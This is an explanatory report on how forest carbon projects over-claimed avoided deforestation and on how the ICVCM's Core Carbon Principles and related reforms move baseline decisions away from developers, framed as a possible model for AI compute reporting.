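# Integrity reforms in carbon markets after the over-crediting scandals, and whether they offer a model for compute reporting

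## What is a carbon credit, and what were the over-crediting scandals?

A carbon credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, that a project has kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. Companies buy credits mainly to offset their own emissions, counting the tonnes they paid for elsewhere against the tonnes they emit. Some companies must do this under a law or an international scheme. The voluntary carbon market consists of purchases by companies that choose to.

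In 2023 journalists and academics reported that most credits from forest protection, a popular type of carbon project, stood for tonnes of emissions that had not been avoided. The parties who earned money from high estimates had played a large part in making them, and reforms since then have tried to give the estimating to someone else. AI developers are in a comparable position when they report training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because they calculate the figure themselves. Whether the carbon market's remedy would suit AI developers depends first on how well it has worked for carbon credits.

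### How a project earns credits

Crediting programmes write methodologies, register projects and issue credits. Verra, a non-profit organisation in Washington, is the largest. Its main standard is the Verified Carbon Standard (VCS), and Verra's *Develop a VCS Project* describes the steps a project follows under it.

The project developer, the company or organisation that runs the project and earns money from its credits, first picks a methodology. This is the rulebook for calculating the baseline, monitoring results and claiming credits. If no existing methodology fits, the developer may propose one. The developer then drafts a project description, and the public gets thirty days to comment. The developer hires an accredited auditing firm, called the verifier, to check the finished description against the rules. If the project passes, the developer can apply to Verra for registration. After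 that, the developer measures the project's results and writes monitoring reports, which the verifier also audits. Verra then does its own review and issues the credits into the developer's account.

According to Verra's *VCS Program Guide* (2025), that last review checks whether the verifier assessed the project properly, and it does not replace the verifier's audit.

The developer can sell the credits directly or through brokers. To claim the tonne, a buyer has to retire the credit, which takes it out of circulation for good so that nobody else can claim it.

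The number of credits comes from a subtraction. ICVCM's *Definitions* (2024), the glossary of the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which awards a quality label to credits, starts from the gap between emissions in the baseline scenario and emissions under the project, and adjusts it for leakage. Forest projects also give up some credits against the risk that the carbon escapes later. Written out:

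credits = baseline emissions − observed emissions − leakage − deduction for the risk of reversal

Baseline emissions are the emissions that the calculation assumes would have occurred without the project. For a forest, they equal the number of hectares that loggers and farmers would have cleared, multiplied by an emission factor, which is the estimated tonnes of carbon dioxide released per hectare cleared. The counterfactual is what would actually have happened without the project. Nobody can observe it, so a baseline is always an estimate, and later visits to the forest can't show whether it was right.

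Observed emissions come from monitoring. Thales West, an environmental geographer at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam who once developed and audited forest carbon projects, told Mongabay that satellites and other tools make it relatively simple to calculate how much forest has been lost.

Leakage is the rise in emissions that a project causes outside its boundary. Farmers who lose access to a protected forest may clear forest in the next valley. If a project reduces the timber harvest in one place, loggers elsewhere may cut more to meet the same demand, which ICVCM calls market leakage. Under Verra's *VCS Program Definitions* (2025), the developer evaluates market leakage and the resulting discount.

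The last deduction is for the risk of reversal, which is the release of carbon for which a project has already earned credits, whether through fire, pests or later felling. Each forest project puts some of its credits into a pooled buffer account, a reserve that nobody can trade and that covers losses across all the forest and farming projects in the programme. The number of credits depends on an analysis of the risks over 100 years, which the developer also prepares.

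The reduction must also meet a requirement that is not part of the sum. It must be additional, meaning that it would not have happened without the money from credits. A landowner who never meant to fell a forest, and who sells credits for leaving it standing, is a free-rider under Verra's definitions. Forest protection projects rely mainly on the baseline to exclude free-riders, so if the baseline forecasts clearing that would not have happened, free-riders can earn credits.

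A hypothetical project shows how an error in the baseline, the first term of the formula, can inflate credits. Suppose the baseline forecasts the loss of 1,000 hectares a year, satellites show that 300 were lost, and the emission factor is 400 tonnes per hectare. The project's calculated saving is 280,000 tonnes, and it receives 210,000 credits after a quarter is deducted for leakage and the buffer combined. Now suppose that only 400 hectares would have been lost without the project. The true saving was 40,000 tonnes, or 30,000 credits after the same deductions. The forecast was two and a half times the true figure, but the project received seven times the credits it should have, because subtracting the 300 hectares actually lost from both figures leaves 700 hectares saved on paper and 100 in reality.

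### Who gains from a high baseline

The developer gains most directly from an inflated baseline. Credits sold for an average of $6.53 in 2023, according to Forest Trends' *The Voluntary Carbon Market Contracted in 2023* (2024). At that price, the invented project would earn almost $1.4 million a year with the inflated baseline and about $196,000 with the accurate one. The rules also gave developers room to seek a higher baseline. The first generation of forest projects could choose among several methodologies, each with its own way of predicting how much forest would disappear, according to *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

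The developer is the verifier's client, so a verifier that hopes for repeat business has little to gain from refusing a generous baseline. Crediting programmes charge fees, and strict rules may send developers to a more lenient competitor. Verra, one such programme, describes its position in the market as impartial, and it neither develops nor audits projects. Brokers benefit when there are more credits to trade.

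Even the buyer has little reason to object to generous baselines. A company that wants to offset 10,000 tonnes needs 10,000 certificates, and generous baselines make certificates plentiful and cheap. If some of those certificates cover tonnes that nobody was ever going to emit, the company won't notice a shortfall the way it would if it received too little coal.

Verra can require a developer to compensate for excess credits, normally within six years of issue, if it finds a material error caused by the developer's fraud, negligence, misrepresentation or mistake. A forecast that followed an approved methodology but was far too high does not fit easily into any of these categories.

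### The scandals of 2023

Bennett's *Looking Back*, a short history of the voluntary carbon market, describes how the press questioned whether offsets were additional even in the market's early years. Independent standards followed, and by 2008 third parties verified 96% of credits. After some weak years, trading grew as companies made net-zero pledges following the Paris Agreement's entry into force in 2016, and it peaked at nearly $2 billion in 2021. Almost all the credits criticized in the next round had therefore passed an audit.

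The over-crediting scandals most affected REDD+, short for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation in developing countries. REDD+ schemes pay to keep threatened forest standing. Those in the voluntary market are mostly single projects, separate from the national and regional REDD+ programmes under the United Nations climate convention.

In January 2023 the Guardian, the German weekly Die Zeit and the non-profit newsroom SourceMaterial reported that more than 90% of Verra's rainforest credits were worthless. According to Carbon Brief's *Cropped 25 January 2023* (2023), the reporters analysed scientific studies of Verra's rainforest schemes, interviewed scientists, industry experts and Indigenous communities, and worked with two groups of scientists to review about two-thirds of Verra's 87 active projects. Verra approved three-quarters of all carbon offsets at the time,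 and the users of its credits included Disney, Shell, Gucci and the band Pearl Jam. Verra denied that its projects consistently received too many credits. It said that the studies ignored the particular causes of deforestation around each project, and that it was already working on a single methodology for all REDD+ projects.

One of the studies behind the reporting, by West and his colleagues, came out in the journal Science that August. It covered 26 REDD+ projects in six countries. The researchers compared each project's forest loss with that of a synthetic control instead of the developer's baseline. Each control was a weighted mix of areas without a project that resembled the project's forest in features such as size and the threat of clearing. Only eight of the 26 projects showed any evidence of reducing deforestation. Eighteen of the 26 had published enough information to count their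 credits, and by the developers' own estimates those 18 could have claimed up to 89 million by 2020. According to Inside Climate News' *Carbon Offsets to Reduce Deforestation Are Significantly Overestimating Their Impact*, the researchers could tie only 5.4 million of those credits, or 6.1%, to a real cut in emissions.

Verra repeated its objections that West's team had matched forests on only a handful of characteristics and that the comparison areas faced no serious threat of deforestation. West accepted one point as useful, about a satellite dataset whose makers had changed their method in 2011. His team removed the comparison areas that the change might have affected, and the finding still held.

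In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) also examined credits from cookstove, wind power and industrial gas projects. They estimated that less than 16% of the nearly one billion tonnes of credits they studied represented real emission reductions.

Later work found that most projects slowed deforestation, but by much less than they claimed. Swinfield and colleagues combined six independent evaluations of 44 REDD+ projects and found that 36 had slowed deforestation. Much of the difference from West's eight out of 26 comes from the standard of evidence, since only 12 of the 36 had slowed it by a statistically significant margin. Together, the 44 projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported. The average project overclaimed only about fourfold, but nine projects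 that issued very large numbers of credits accounted for much of the total excess, according to the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests*. Two projects in Madagascar and one in Peru claimed less than they achieved.

Verra's complaint about local conditions implies that hidden differences between the project and comparison forests produced the gap. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) reject that explanation in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*.

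### The fall in the market's value

Buyers pulled back quickly. Forest Trends, a non-profit whose Ecosystem Marketplace unit surveys the trade, put the value of the voluntary market at $723 million in 2023, with the volume of transactions down 56% in a year. REDD+ credits lost 62% of their value. Market participants blamed the bad press and said buyers were waiting for guidance from the new integrity bodies. Tran's *Meeting the Moment, Making the Market* puts the market's value at $535 million in 2024, the third yearly fall in a row and roughly the level of 2020.

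The University of Cambridge describes the same collapse as a fall from a 2022 peak of $2 billion to about a quarter of that. Ecosystem Marketplace dates the peak to 2021, but the disagreement is small, because the market shrank by about $1.1 billion in 2023 and so must still have been worth about $1.8 billion in 2022.

Companies kept using credits, however. They retired credits covering 182 million tonnes in 2024, according to Forest Trends' *Benchmark Report Finds the Voluntary Carbon Market in Transition* (2025), and the yearly figure has stayed high and roughly level since 2021. Trading shrank far more than offsetting did, and Tran suspects that brokers and trading desks were speculating less. Some buyers have since begun to commit money well before delivery. *State of Carbon Credits 2025*, by Sylvera, a firm that rates credits, values forward purchase deals at $12.3 billion, more than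 twelve times the spot market.

### The decisions that the reforms move

Programmes have largely phased out the first generation of REDD+ methodologies, though by April 2026 the next generation was not yet fully in use. Swinfield and colleagues regard it as critical to hand the assessment to parties without a conflict of interest, and also as insufficient on its own. They want programmes to certify credits only after measuring what happened in credible comparison areas. Four reforms matter most here, and each takes a different decision away from whoever used to make it:

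- Under the Core Carbon Principles, a set of ten quality principles, the ICVCM decides which programmes and methodologies may use its label. Previously a buyer had little to go on beyond the word of the programme that issued the credit.
- With a jurisdictional baseline, Verra hires firms, its data service providers, to measure past deforestation across a whole country, state or province and to map where the risk lies. Developers take their baselines from that work and no longer forecast their own.
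- An ex post baseline does away with the forecast. Someone measures afterwards how much forest disappeared in comparable places without a project, and the rules for picking those places decide much of the result.
- In the Article 6.4 mechanism, the crediting system that the United Nations runs under the Paris Agreement, UN rules require a downward adjustment: the baseline has to start below expected emissions and fall further over time, whatever the developer would have chosen.

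## Why did credits overstate the forest saved when project developers chose the baseline?

Under the first generation of REDD+ methodologies, a developer chose a reference area, meaning a stretch of unprotected forest that should face the same threats as the project. The developer measured how much of it people had cleared in the years before the project began, forecast future clearing from that, and used the forecast as the project's baseline. The baseline rises if the reference area is under heavier threat than the project, or if the developer forecasts that clearing will speed up. Swinfield and colleagues found signs of both when they compared developers' figures with what later happened in similar forest without a project.

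### How researchers find similar forest

Each of the six evaluations in the synthesis uses either matching or synthetic controls to identify land that resembled the project area before the project started, then measures how much forest that land lost afterwards.

Matching compares land inside a project with similar unprotected land elsewhere. Swinfield's team uses an algorithm that samples satellite pixels, each 30 metres square, from across the project. For each one, it looks for unprotected pixels in the same country and ecological region that had the same forest status at the project's start and five and ten years earlier. These must be at least 5 kilometres from the project, to limit the effect of leakage. The algorithm then picks the pixel closest in elevation, slope, surrounding forest cover and travel time to healthcare, which is a proxy for access to markets. The researchers repeat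 this 100 times with different samples and discard any set that still differs noticeably from the project. They use the average loss in the remaining matched pixels to estimate how much forest would have been lost without the project.

The synthetic control that West's team used in 2023 is a weighted mix of whole areas, often circles of the project's size placed at random around the country. Researchers choose the weights so that the mix matches the project area's past forest loss and other characteristics. Suppose a mix of 60% area A and 40% area B lost forest at the same pace as the project area until the project began in 2010. The mix's loss after 2010 is then the estimate of what the project area would have lost without the project.

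Either way, a change of government or a rise in beef prices affects the comparison land as well as the project, so the comparison reflects changes that a forecast might miss. But the two areas are matched only on measured characteristics, so they may differ in others.

### The size of the overstatement

Most of the 44 projects did slow deforestation, but developers' certified figures were too high by a statistically significant margin in 32 of the 42 projects that had more than one independent estimate. Swinfield and colleagues' tenfold figure is the ratio for all the projects together (10.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.4 to 26.5), while their fourfold figure is the average of the projects' individual ratios (4.1, with an interval from 2.7 to 7.0).

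The average is lower partly because it gives small and huge projects equal weight. It also leaves out the eight projects that lost more forest than their controls, because a ratio would be meaningless for them. Excluding the nine largest issuers, over-crediting was about fourfold. The larger figure is the better guide for someone who bought credits across the whole market, since the big issuers supplied so many of them.

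Five of the six evaluations come from researchers who also co-wrote the synthesis. The exception is *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which applied synthetic controls to 52 projects, counted as 66 units because some had several sites. According to iDiv, the German research centre of one co-author, 21 units lost significantly less forest than expected and 11 lost more than their controls. The paper estimates that only 13.2% of tradable credits represented real emission cuts. That is about twice the share in earlier work, an increase that Down To Earth's *Only 19% of REDD+ tropical forest offsets meet targets* attributes to a broader and more recent set of projects and more robust methods.

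### Splitting the excess into causes

Swinfield and colleagues had enough data on 17 projects to turn the independent estimate into the certified one by replacing one component at a time. The figures are the median percentage of a project's forest saved per year.

| Ingredient replaced | Forest saved (% per year) | Change | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: independent estimate | 0.18 | | |
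| Loss inside the project, as the developer measured it | 0.20 | +0.02 | about 2% |
| Developer's reference area in place of matched controls | 0.64 | +0.44 | 57% |
| Loss in the reference area, scaled to developers' maps | 0.35 | −0.29 | −38% |
| Developer's forecast: certified estimate | 0.95 | +0.60 | 78% |

The whole gap is 0.95 − 0.18 = 0.77, and each share is one step's change divided by 0.77. Every step starts where the one before it ended, so the changes have to add up to the gap, and the shares to 100%. (The first share is nearer 2.6%, which is why the rounded column comes to 99.)

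The negative share comes from a change of maps. For the first three rows, the researchers measured loss in the reference areas on a European Union map of tropical moist forest. Developers used their own maps, which typically showed 58% as much clearing inside the projects as the EU map did. Project documents did not give the loss in reference areas, so the researchers assumed that the same 58% applied there. On that assumption, the developers' own data would have supported a baseline of 0.35 rather than 0.64, and their forecasts must account for the whole increase from 0.35 to 0.95.

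The forecast's share therefore depends heavily on one assumed ratio. It is 40% (0.31 out of 0.77) without the adjustment and 78% with it, while the reference area's contribution, measured on developers' maps, shrinks to about 19%. The effect of forecasting is also inferred, as the part of the gap that the other steps don't explain. Swinfield's team acknowledge considerable uncertainty in the split, and with only 17 projects, most of the individual steps are not statistically significant, although the overall gap is. The table is good evidence that reference areas and forecasts together produced the excess, but weak evidence about which contributed more.

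### Reference areas closer to the road

The rules required a project to be standing forest when it began, so its own history contained almost no clearing from which to project a trend. Developers therefore had a legitimate reason to use land outside the project to set the baseline, but their choice of that land was the problem.

The reference area for Project 958 in Peru was next to the project but differed from it in accessibility and forest cover. The average travel time was 13.8 hours in the reference area and 25.5 hours in the project. Forest covered 78% of the reference area at the start of its measuring period, against 95% of the project. Land that is easier to reach and already partly cleared is more likely to lose the rest of its trees.

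Swinfield and colleagues found the same pattern across the 17 projects. Reference areas were more accessible and less forested than the projects, and in 14 cases they included places easier to reach than anywhere in the project. The matched controls did not differ meaningfully from the projects on any measured characteristic. Reference areas lost a median of 0.69% of their forest a year, compared with 0.41% for the matched controls, but in so small a sample that difference could be due to chance. According to the paper's methods, the reference-area rate also covers the years before the projects began and the control rate the years after, so some of the difference may reflect changes in deforestation over time rather than a poor choice of reference area.

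The developer of the Mai Ndombe project in the Democratic Republic of Congo chose a reference area about 650 kilometres away, in a region apparently more populated and closer to major markets, according to *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets* (West, Bomfim and Haya, 2024). The project's methodology, VM0009, set no limit on how much a reference area could differ from the project in its exposure to clearing. The other three methodologies generally set limits of 10% to 30%.

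### Four rulebooks to choose from

The same three researchers examined how much the choice of methodology could move a baseline. Verra had approved four main ones for this kind of project:

- VM0006 extends a historical average or trend, and reduces it as the forest runs out.
- VM0009 fits an S-shaped curve, which can rise steeply in a project's early years, and makes no such reduction.
- VM0007 and VM0015 usually forecast clearing for a whole region and then place it on a risk map, starting with the most threatened pixels. Only the clearing that falls inside the project counts towards its baseline, so a map that puts the danger there is worth more credits.

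West and colleagues took four real projects, one from each methodology, and built seven alternative baselines for each project by applying all four methodologies with different permitted options. The table gives the total forecast clearing in hectares, from each project's start to 2017, 2018 or 2020.

| Project | Lowest alternative | Highest alternative | Official baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1112, Brazil | 363 | 8,713 | 4,547 |
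| 1396, Colombia | 931 | 3,166 | 8,735 |
| 934 (Mai Ndombe), DR Congo | 11,271 | 60,512 | 66,896 |
| 944, Peru | 3,092 | 77,943 | 26,528 |

On average, the highest alternative baseline was more than 14 times the lowest, and 23 of the 28 alternatives were below the official baseline. In Colombia and Congo, the official baseline exceeded all seven alternatives.

Developers could get very different baselines even under a single methodology. For the Brazilian project, VM0007 gave a baseline of 8,713 hectares over the first five years with one risk-mapping algorithm and 320 with another, and both algorithms came from software that developers commonly use. A validation test should have excluded poor maps by checking how well each one reproduced past clearing. Early versions of VM0007 and VM0015 required a score of at least 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the landscape, but later versions set a much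 lower minimum. An earlier review by West found that nine projects had passed with scores no higher than 11.7%, including three below 1%.

The comparison with the official baselines is less precise than the comparison among the alternatives, because the researchers used their own forest data, simplified some steps, and replaced Mai Ndombe's distant reference area with a band of land around the project. These differences don't affect the spread among alternative baselines for the same project, which comes from the rules and the options they allow.

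The results show that developers could have profited by choosing whichever method gave the highest baseline, but not that any particular developer did so. Swinfield and colleagues found that most projects could have obtained a more credible estimate with another methodology or other settings. In four projects, VM0006 gave estimates close to the independent evaluations. But using VM0006 did not guarantee a credible baseline. The Colombian project had used it, and its official baseline for the first five years was more than seven times what West's team obtained with the same methodology.

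### The industry's objections

Forest maps are the subject of the most technical complaint. Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, attacked the 2023 study by West's team for relying on Global Forest Change, a worldwide satellite dataset that misses some clearing and reports some that never happened. If these errors are equally common in the project and its control, then:

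measured difference = true difference × (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the drier forests of southern and eastern Africa, they put the detection rate at 0.19 and the false alarm rate at 0.08, so the data would show only 11% of the forest a project saved. In wet tropical forest, the rates are 0.83 and 0.002, so the data would show about 83%. That 17% understatement is far too small to explain a tenfold gap.

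Five of the eleven critics worked for Space Intelligence, a company that sells data to forest projects, and another sat unpaid on a Verra advisory group. Some of their points are still strong. They reran the synthetic controls and found that 24 of 30 failed at least one of two stricter tests of fit. Dropping one filter reversed the result for seven projects. Three of the four areas compared with Mai Ndombe's rainforest were mostly savanna. They also corrected two calculations, which raised the share of credits backed by real savings from 6.1% to 9.8%.

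Swinfield and colleagues tested the complaint about maps on 36 projects, using the EU map that three of the six evaluations rely on. The map showed median clearing of 0.26% a year inside the projects, while developers had reported 0.17%. Under a narrower definition of deforestation, the two figures were about equal. These results answer the complaint for moist forest, but only inside projects, because developers seldom published the loss in their reference areas. They don't answer it for Global Forest Change in dry woodland, which the EU map doesn't cover.

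Calyx Global's *The REDD controversy* compares the baseline of one such project, in Tanzania, with historical forest loss. Because satellite data might understate clearing fivefold, the firm, which rates credits, raised the project's historical loss from 7 hectares a year to 35. The developer's baseline still grew from about twice the adjusted rate in 2018 to about 15 times that rate within five years.

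Verra objected that the studies contradict one another. Two early evaluations both covered 12 Brazilian projects. West's team found that four of them had slowed forest loss, while a team led by Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño found that 11 had slowed deforestation. This is a good reason to distrust a single study's verdict on a single project. But the disagreement is about whether projects had any effect, and estimates of small effects can easily fall on either side of zero. The evaluations agree that projects generally achieved less than they claimed. Verra itself judged the Guizar-Coutiño study moderately reliable and useful. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues reworked that analysis in 2026 and found that 23 projects had together claimed about 123,000 hectares of avoided deforestation, 3.9 times the roughly 32,000 hectares that the evidence supported. Five of the 23 had claimed too little.

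Some industry studies reach the opposite conclusion. Everland assessed 45 projects in a white paper and concluded that crediting had been robust over 20 years, according to the summary in We Mean Business Coalition's *REDD+ Baselines Revised* (2025). In *A holistic approach to assessing REDD+ forest loss baselines*, Pauly (2024) built a range from the losses at several control sites in Cambodia and found that three project baselines fell within or below it. This test is easy to pass, though, because a baseline can be near the top of the range even if the most likely loss is much lower.

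Verra's objection about local conditions is the hardest to settle, because satellite images don't show changes in farming practices or disputes over land. If developers chose forests because of such threats, the controls faced less danger than the projects, and the evaluations understate what the projects saved. Verra says developers learn about these pressures through extensive work on the ground. West, Alford-Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation*, reply that developers almost always built baselines from satellite images without input from local people. They cite one exception, the Suruí project in Brazil, which drew on Indigenous knowledge. Its baseline was the only one of 12 in the Brazilian Amazon whose trend agreed with a synthetic control.

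Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues tested how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain the gap. They compared it with accessibility, the strongest influence they could measure on where projects were located. They first assumed that the unmeasured factor was linked as strongly as accessibility to both project location and forest loss, and recalculated each project's savings in the way most favourable to the developer. Thirteen of the 23 projects had still claimed too much. The number fell to eight with a factor twice as strong as accessibility, and to six with one three times as strong.

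A strong enough hidden factor could explain the gaps for most of these projects, but even the strongest one imagined could not explain the widest gaps. How much this weakens the finding depends on how likely such a factor is, and nobody has identified one that strong in research on REDD+. The test also assumes fairly simple relationships between the factors and forest loss, and it covers only moist forest.

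## What do the Core Carbon Principles require, and who decides whether a method meets them?

Verra had approved all four of the methodologies that gave such different baselines for the same forests. The market responded to that problem with the ICVCM, which awards the Core Carbon Principles (CCP) label. The ICVCM issues no credits and judges the rules of the organisations that do.

### The people who decide

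The ICVCM began in October 2021. According to ICVCM's *Summary Report Governing Board meeting 44* (2025), its key partners from the start were BSI, the British standards body, and IETA, a trade association for the emissions trading business. Philanthropies fund it. ICVCM's *The Core Carbon Principles Impact Report 2025* (2025) lists eight funders, including the Bezos Earth Fund, Bloomberg Philanthropies and Google.org, and none of the eight is a crediting programme or project developer.

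A Governing Board makes the final decisions. In July 2026 it had 19 members: a chair, 13 independent members, two representatives of Indigenous Peoples and local communities, and three market participants. The market participants cannot vote on programmes or methodologies because ICVCM treats them as having a conflict of interest in every such decision (ICVCM, 2026). Independent members must declare any conflicts before each meeting, and only those who declare none can vote.

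Market participants may still be able to join the discussion. One of them, Mary Grady, recused herself from the part of the April 2026 meeting that dealt with methodologies, according to the minutes (ICVCM, 2026). She would not have needed to if the rules already kept all market participants out of the room. When a market seat on the board fell vacant in 2025, the ICVCM invited public applications and judged them against criteria agreed with its governance committee (ICVCM, *Summary Report Governing Board meeting 47*, 2026).

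Before a case reaches the board, either the ICVCM's own experts or working groups drawn from across the market assess the methodology. These working groups can include companies that buy, develop or certify credits. An Expert Panel gives technical advice. The Standards Oversight Committee, made up of independent board members, then considers the findings and recommends a decision to the board.

The programme that submitted the methodology can respond to two drafts of the evaluation and has a right to a hearing. Outsiders can send comments, but the full evaluation report stays confidential. The ICVCM publishes the decision and, in most cases, a paper with the board's observations.

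### The ten principles

The ICVCM published the principles in March 2023, after a consultation that drew more than 5,000 comments. In July it published the Assessment Framework, which turned the principles into criteria that assessors could apply.

| Group | Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Effective governance | The programme is transparent and accountable, and keeps improving |
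| | Tracking | A registry identifies every project and credit |
| | Transparency | Anyone can find and understand the information about a project |
| | Independent validation and verification | Third parties audit the projects |
| Emissions impact | Additionality | The reduction would not have happened without income from credits |
| | Permanence | The carbon stays out of the atmosphere, or the programme makes up for reversals |
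| | Robust quantification | The calculation is conservative, complete and scientific |
| | No double counting | Each tonne counts only once towards a target |
| Sustainable development | Benefits and safeguards | Projects meet or exceed good social and environmental practice |
| | Contribution to net zero | Projects don't lock in emissions or technologies that are incompatible with net zero by mid-century |

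Additionality and quantification are the principles most relevant to over-crediting. The verification principle requires an independent auditor, but its wording does not prevent the developer from choosing and paying that auditor.

### Two approvals before a label

The ICVCM first assesses how the programme governs itself, runs its registry and protects people affected by its projects. The Global Carbon Council, a programme based in Qatar, waited 18 months for approval, from October 2024 to April 2026 (ICVCM, 2026). The decision bars it from charging issuance fees for the label.

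Programmes often change their rules to meet the principles. ICVCM (2026) reports that Rainbow, which credits industrial and carbon removal projects, drew up a plan for winding itself down and tightened its conflict-of-interest rules. Plan Vivo, a programme for community land projects, used to allow individual experts to audit projects, but it can now apply the Core Carbon Principles label only to credits from projects that use accredited auditing bodies.

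The programme assessment has excluded few large issuers. The first three programmes to pass, in April 2024, held 29% of the market, according to S&P Global (2024). A month later, Verra and a forest programme called ART also passed, which raised the share to 98%, according to S&P Global's *First project methodologies of carbon credits to be approved by June* (2024).

The second assessment, of the methodology, excludes far more than the first. ICVCM's *Assessment Status* confirms that a credit needs both approvals to carry the label. The board can approve a methodology outright, approve it with conditions, refuse it, or require specific changes before reconsidering it.

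### Testing additionality

In July 2024 the board rejected the eight existing methodologies for renewable energy. A wind farm earns money from electricity, so investors may build it even if it can't sell credits, and the board wanted a more reliable test of whether they would build without that income. Verra and Gold Standard, another large programme, both use all eight methodologies, so the rejections take up 16 lines in the status table on ICVCM's *Rice Cultivation Methane Avoidance* page.

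Verra revised one of the eight, for power plants connected to the grid, and the board approved the new version in April 2026. According to ICVCM's *Integrity Council announces new batch of assessment decisions*, the approval is conditional on the project passing a benchmark analysis, which compares its expected financial performance with the level that would make it viable. Income from credits must decisively improve that performance and raise it to the benchmark or above.

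Suppose investors require a return of 10%, and a planned wind farm would return 7% without credits. If credits raise the return to 10.5%, the farm passes. If they raise it only to 8%, it fails, because credits would not be enough to get it built. A farm that would return 11% without credits fails too, since investors would have built it anyway.

The answer depends on forecasts of building costs, electricity prices and credit prices. The ICVCM has made the test harder to pass, but the developer still supplies the forecasts for the verifier to check.

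The board chose a different test for Gold Standard's rice farming methodology, which credits farmers for cutting methane by draining their fields from time to time. It approved the methodology only for projects that use an "activity penetration" test, which looks at how common the practice already is. Programmes had issued about 50,000 credits under the methodology by then. As far as the ICVCM knows, none of them meets the condition (*Integrity Council announces assessment decisions*).

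### Testing the calculation

The rice approval's second condition concerns quantification. ICVCM's *Decision on the approval of a carbon-credit Category* (2026) requires projects to account for the risk that soil loses carbon when farmers change how they manage water. A calculation that counted only methane would omit part of the climate effect and so would not meet the completeness requirement.

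Market leakage, when other loggers make up for a smaller harvest, raised the same problem in forest management. ACR, an American programme, made no deduction for it if a project reduced its output of wood products by less than 5%. The board now requires a deduction from those projects as well.

In early 2026, the board approved an older version of the same methodology, but credits for reduced emissions qualify only if a verifier has confirmed a "dynamic evaluation", which retests the baseline during the project. Credits for carbon removed from the atmosphere can qualify without one. The ICVCM expected 2.7 million of the 13.3 million credits already issued under that version to be eligible immediately.

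For cookstoves, the main difficulty is one multiplier, the fraction of the wood saved that is non-renewable. An efficient stove burns less firewood, but if the trees would have grown back anyway, burning less does little to reduce carbon dioxide in the long run. The calculation therefore multiplies the wood saved by the non-renewable fraction. A household that saves two tonnes of wood a year earns credit for 1.8 tonnes if the fraction is 0.9, but only 0.6 tonnes if it is 0.3.

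The ICVCM has set strict conditions on this fraction, which could reduce the number of credits per project, according to S&P Global (2025). By December 2025 the board had approved four cookstove methodologies. It rejected two others from Gold Standard, and Verra withdrew an older one before the board could rule on it.

Assessors also looked at the definitions in VM0048, Verra's new methodology for forest protection. During their review, Verra added a clear definition of forest cover and a rule on the smallest patch of land that a satellite map must distinguish. It also took steps to stop developers from redrawing a project's boundary to gain credits. Definitions and map rules can change how much clearing a developer reports, as the comparison with the European Union map showed.

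### The label covers the method, not the tonnes

All these conditions apply to whole classes of projects. The ICVCM does not measure a project's forest or recalculate its credits. If one wind farm developer forecasts electricity prices honestly and another understates them to pass the benchmark test, both projects can get the label unless the verifier or the programme notices.

After approval, the ICVCM receives annual reports from programmes, carries out spot checks, investigates complaints and follows market data. These checks can reveal that a methodology is working badly, but a buyer who wants to know whether a particular project's figure is right still has to rely on the verifier, the programme or a rating agency.

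### Most approvals are for future credits

The first methodologies to pass, in June 2024, covered projects that capture gas from landfills or destroy chemicals that damage the ozone layer. There were seven of them, and they accounted for about 27 million credits, according to Argus Media's *ICVCM approves methodologies covering 27mn credits* (2024). Many later approvals brought in few existing credits or none:

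- Three forest protection methodologies passed in November 2024, before anyone had issued credits under them.
- Three methodologies for biochar, a charcoal-like material that stores carbon in soil, were also new when they passed in August 2025, according to ICVCM's *Integrity Council approves Biochar & Improved Forest Management methodologies*.
- Programmes had issued about 6.4 million credits under the coal-mine methane methodology that passed in April 2026, but the ICVCM expected few to meet its conditions.

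The ICVCM acknowledges this pattern. Most of its approvals are for new versions of methodologies, which it attributes to the height of the bar.

The board does not always follow the committee's recommendations. In July 2026 it failed to agree on three methodologies, for biochar, geological carbon storage and carbon capture. The main difficulty was how projects should account for the energy they buy, and the board sent the matter back to the committee. The following month, Verra (2026) announced two more approvals, for rice farming and landfill gas. ICVCM's *Integrity Council announces CCP-Eligible program decisions*, which covers the July meeting, gives running totals of 13 programmes, 41 approved methodologies and 25 refused.

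Those totals leave out the methodologies that programmes never put to a decision. The status table marks 13 entries as withdrawn, although programmes replaced several of them with newer versions that passed. The most important omission is the first generation of REDD+ methodologies. Verra left five old forest methodologies out of its application, including the four that West and colleagues compared. These five had produced most of the REDD+ credits on the market and about a quarter of all carbon credits that companies retired in 2023, according to ICVCM's *Integrity Council approves three REDD+ methodologies*.

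The ICVCM has therefore never ruled on the methodologies behind the scandals. Credits issued under them cannot carry the label, which helps buyers who look for it, but withholding the label neither corrects those credits nor removes them from sale. Verra separately requires active projects that protect forest from unplanned clearing to move to VM0048 and recalculate.

### Supply and price

In slides from February 2025, ICVCM (2025) estimated that its approved methodologies covered about 50.5 million credits. Later estimates come from MSCI, a financial data company.

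| Date | Approved for the label | Still available | Retired or cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | not given | 51 million | not given |
| 27 January 2026 | 105 million | 52 million | 53 million |
| 20 April 2026 | 107 million | 63 million | 44 million |
| 17 July 2026 | 115 million | not given | not given |

The total appears to double between November and January because the ICVCM changed what it reported. The 51 million included only unretired credits, while the 105 million also included retired ones. The reported number of retired credits then fell by nine million. Retirement is permanent, so MSCI must have revised its estimates, and small changes in these figures mean little.

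Supply is small. The 63 million credits available in April 2026 would last about four months at the rate companies retired credits in 2024. Amy Merrill, the ICVCM's chief executive, told S&P Global in October 2025 that some large programmes had held credits back from assessment so they could move projects to new methodologies first. She expected supply to grow from 2026.

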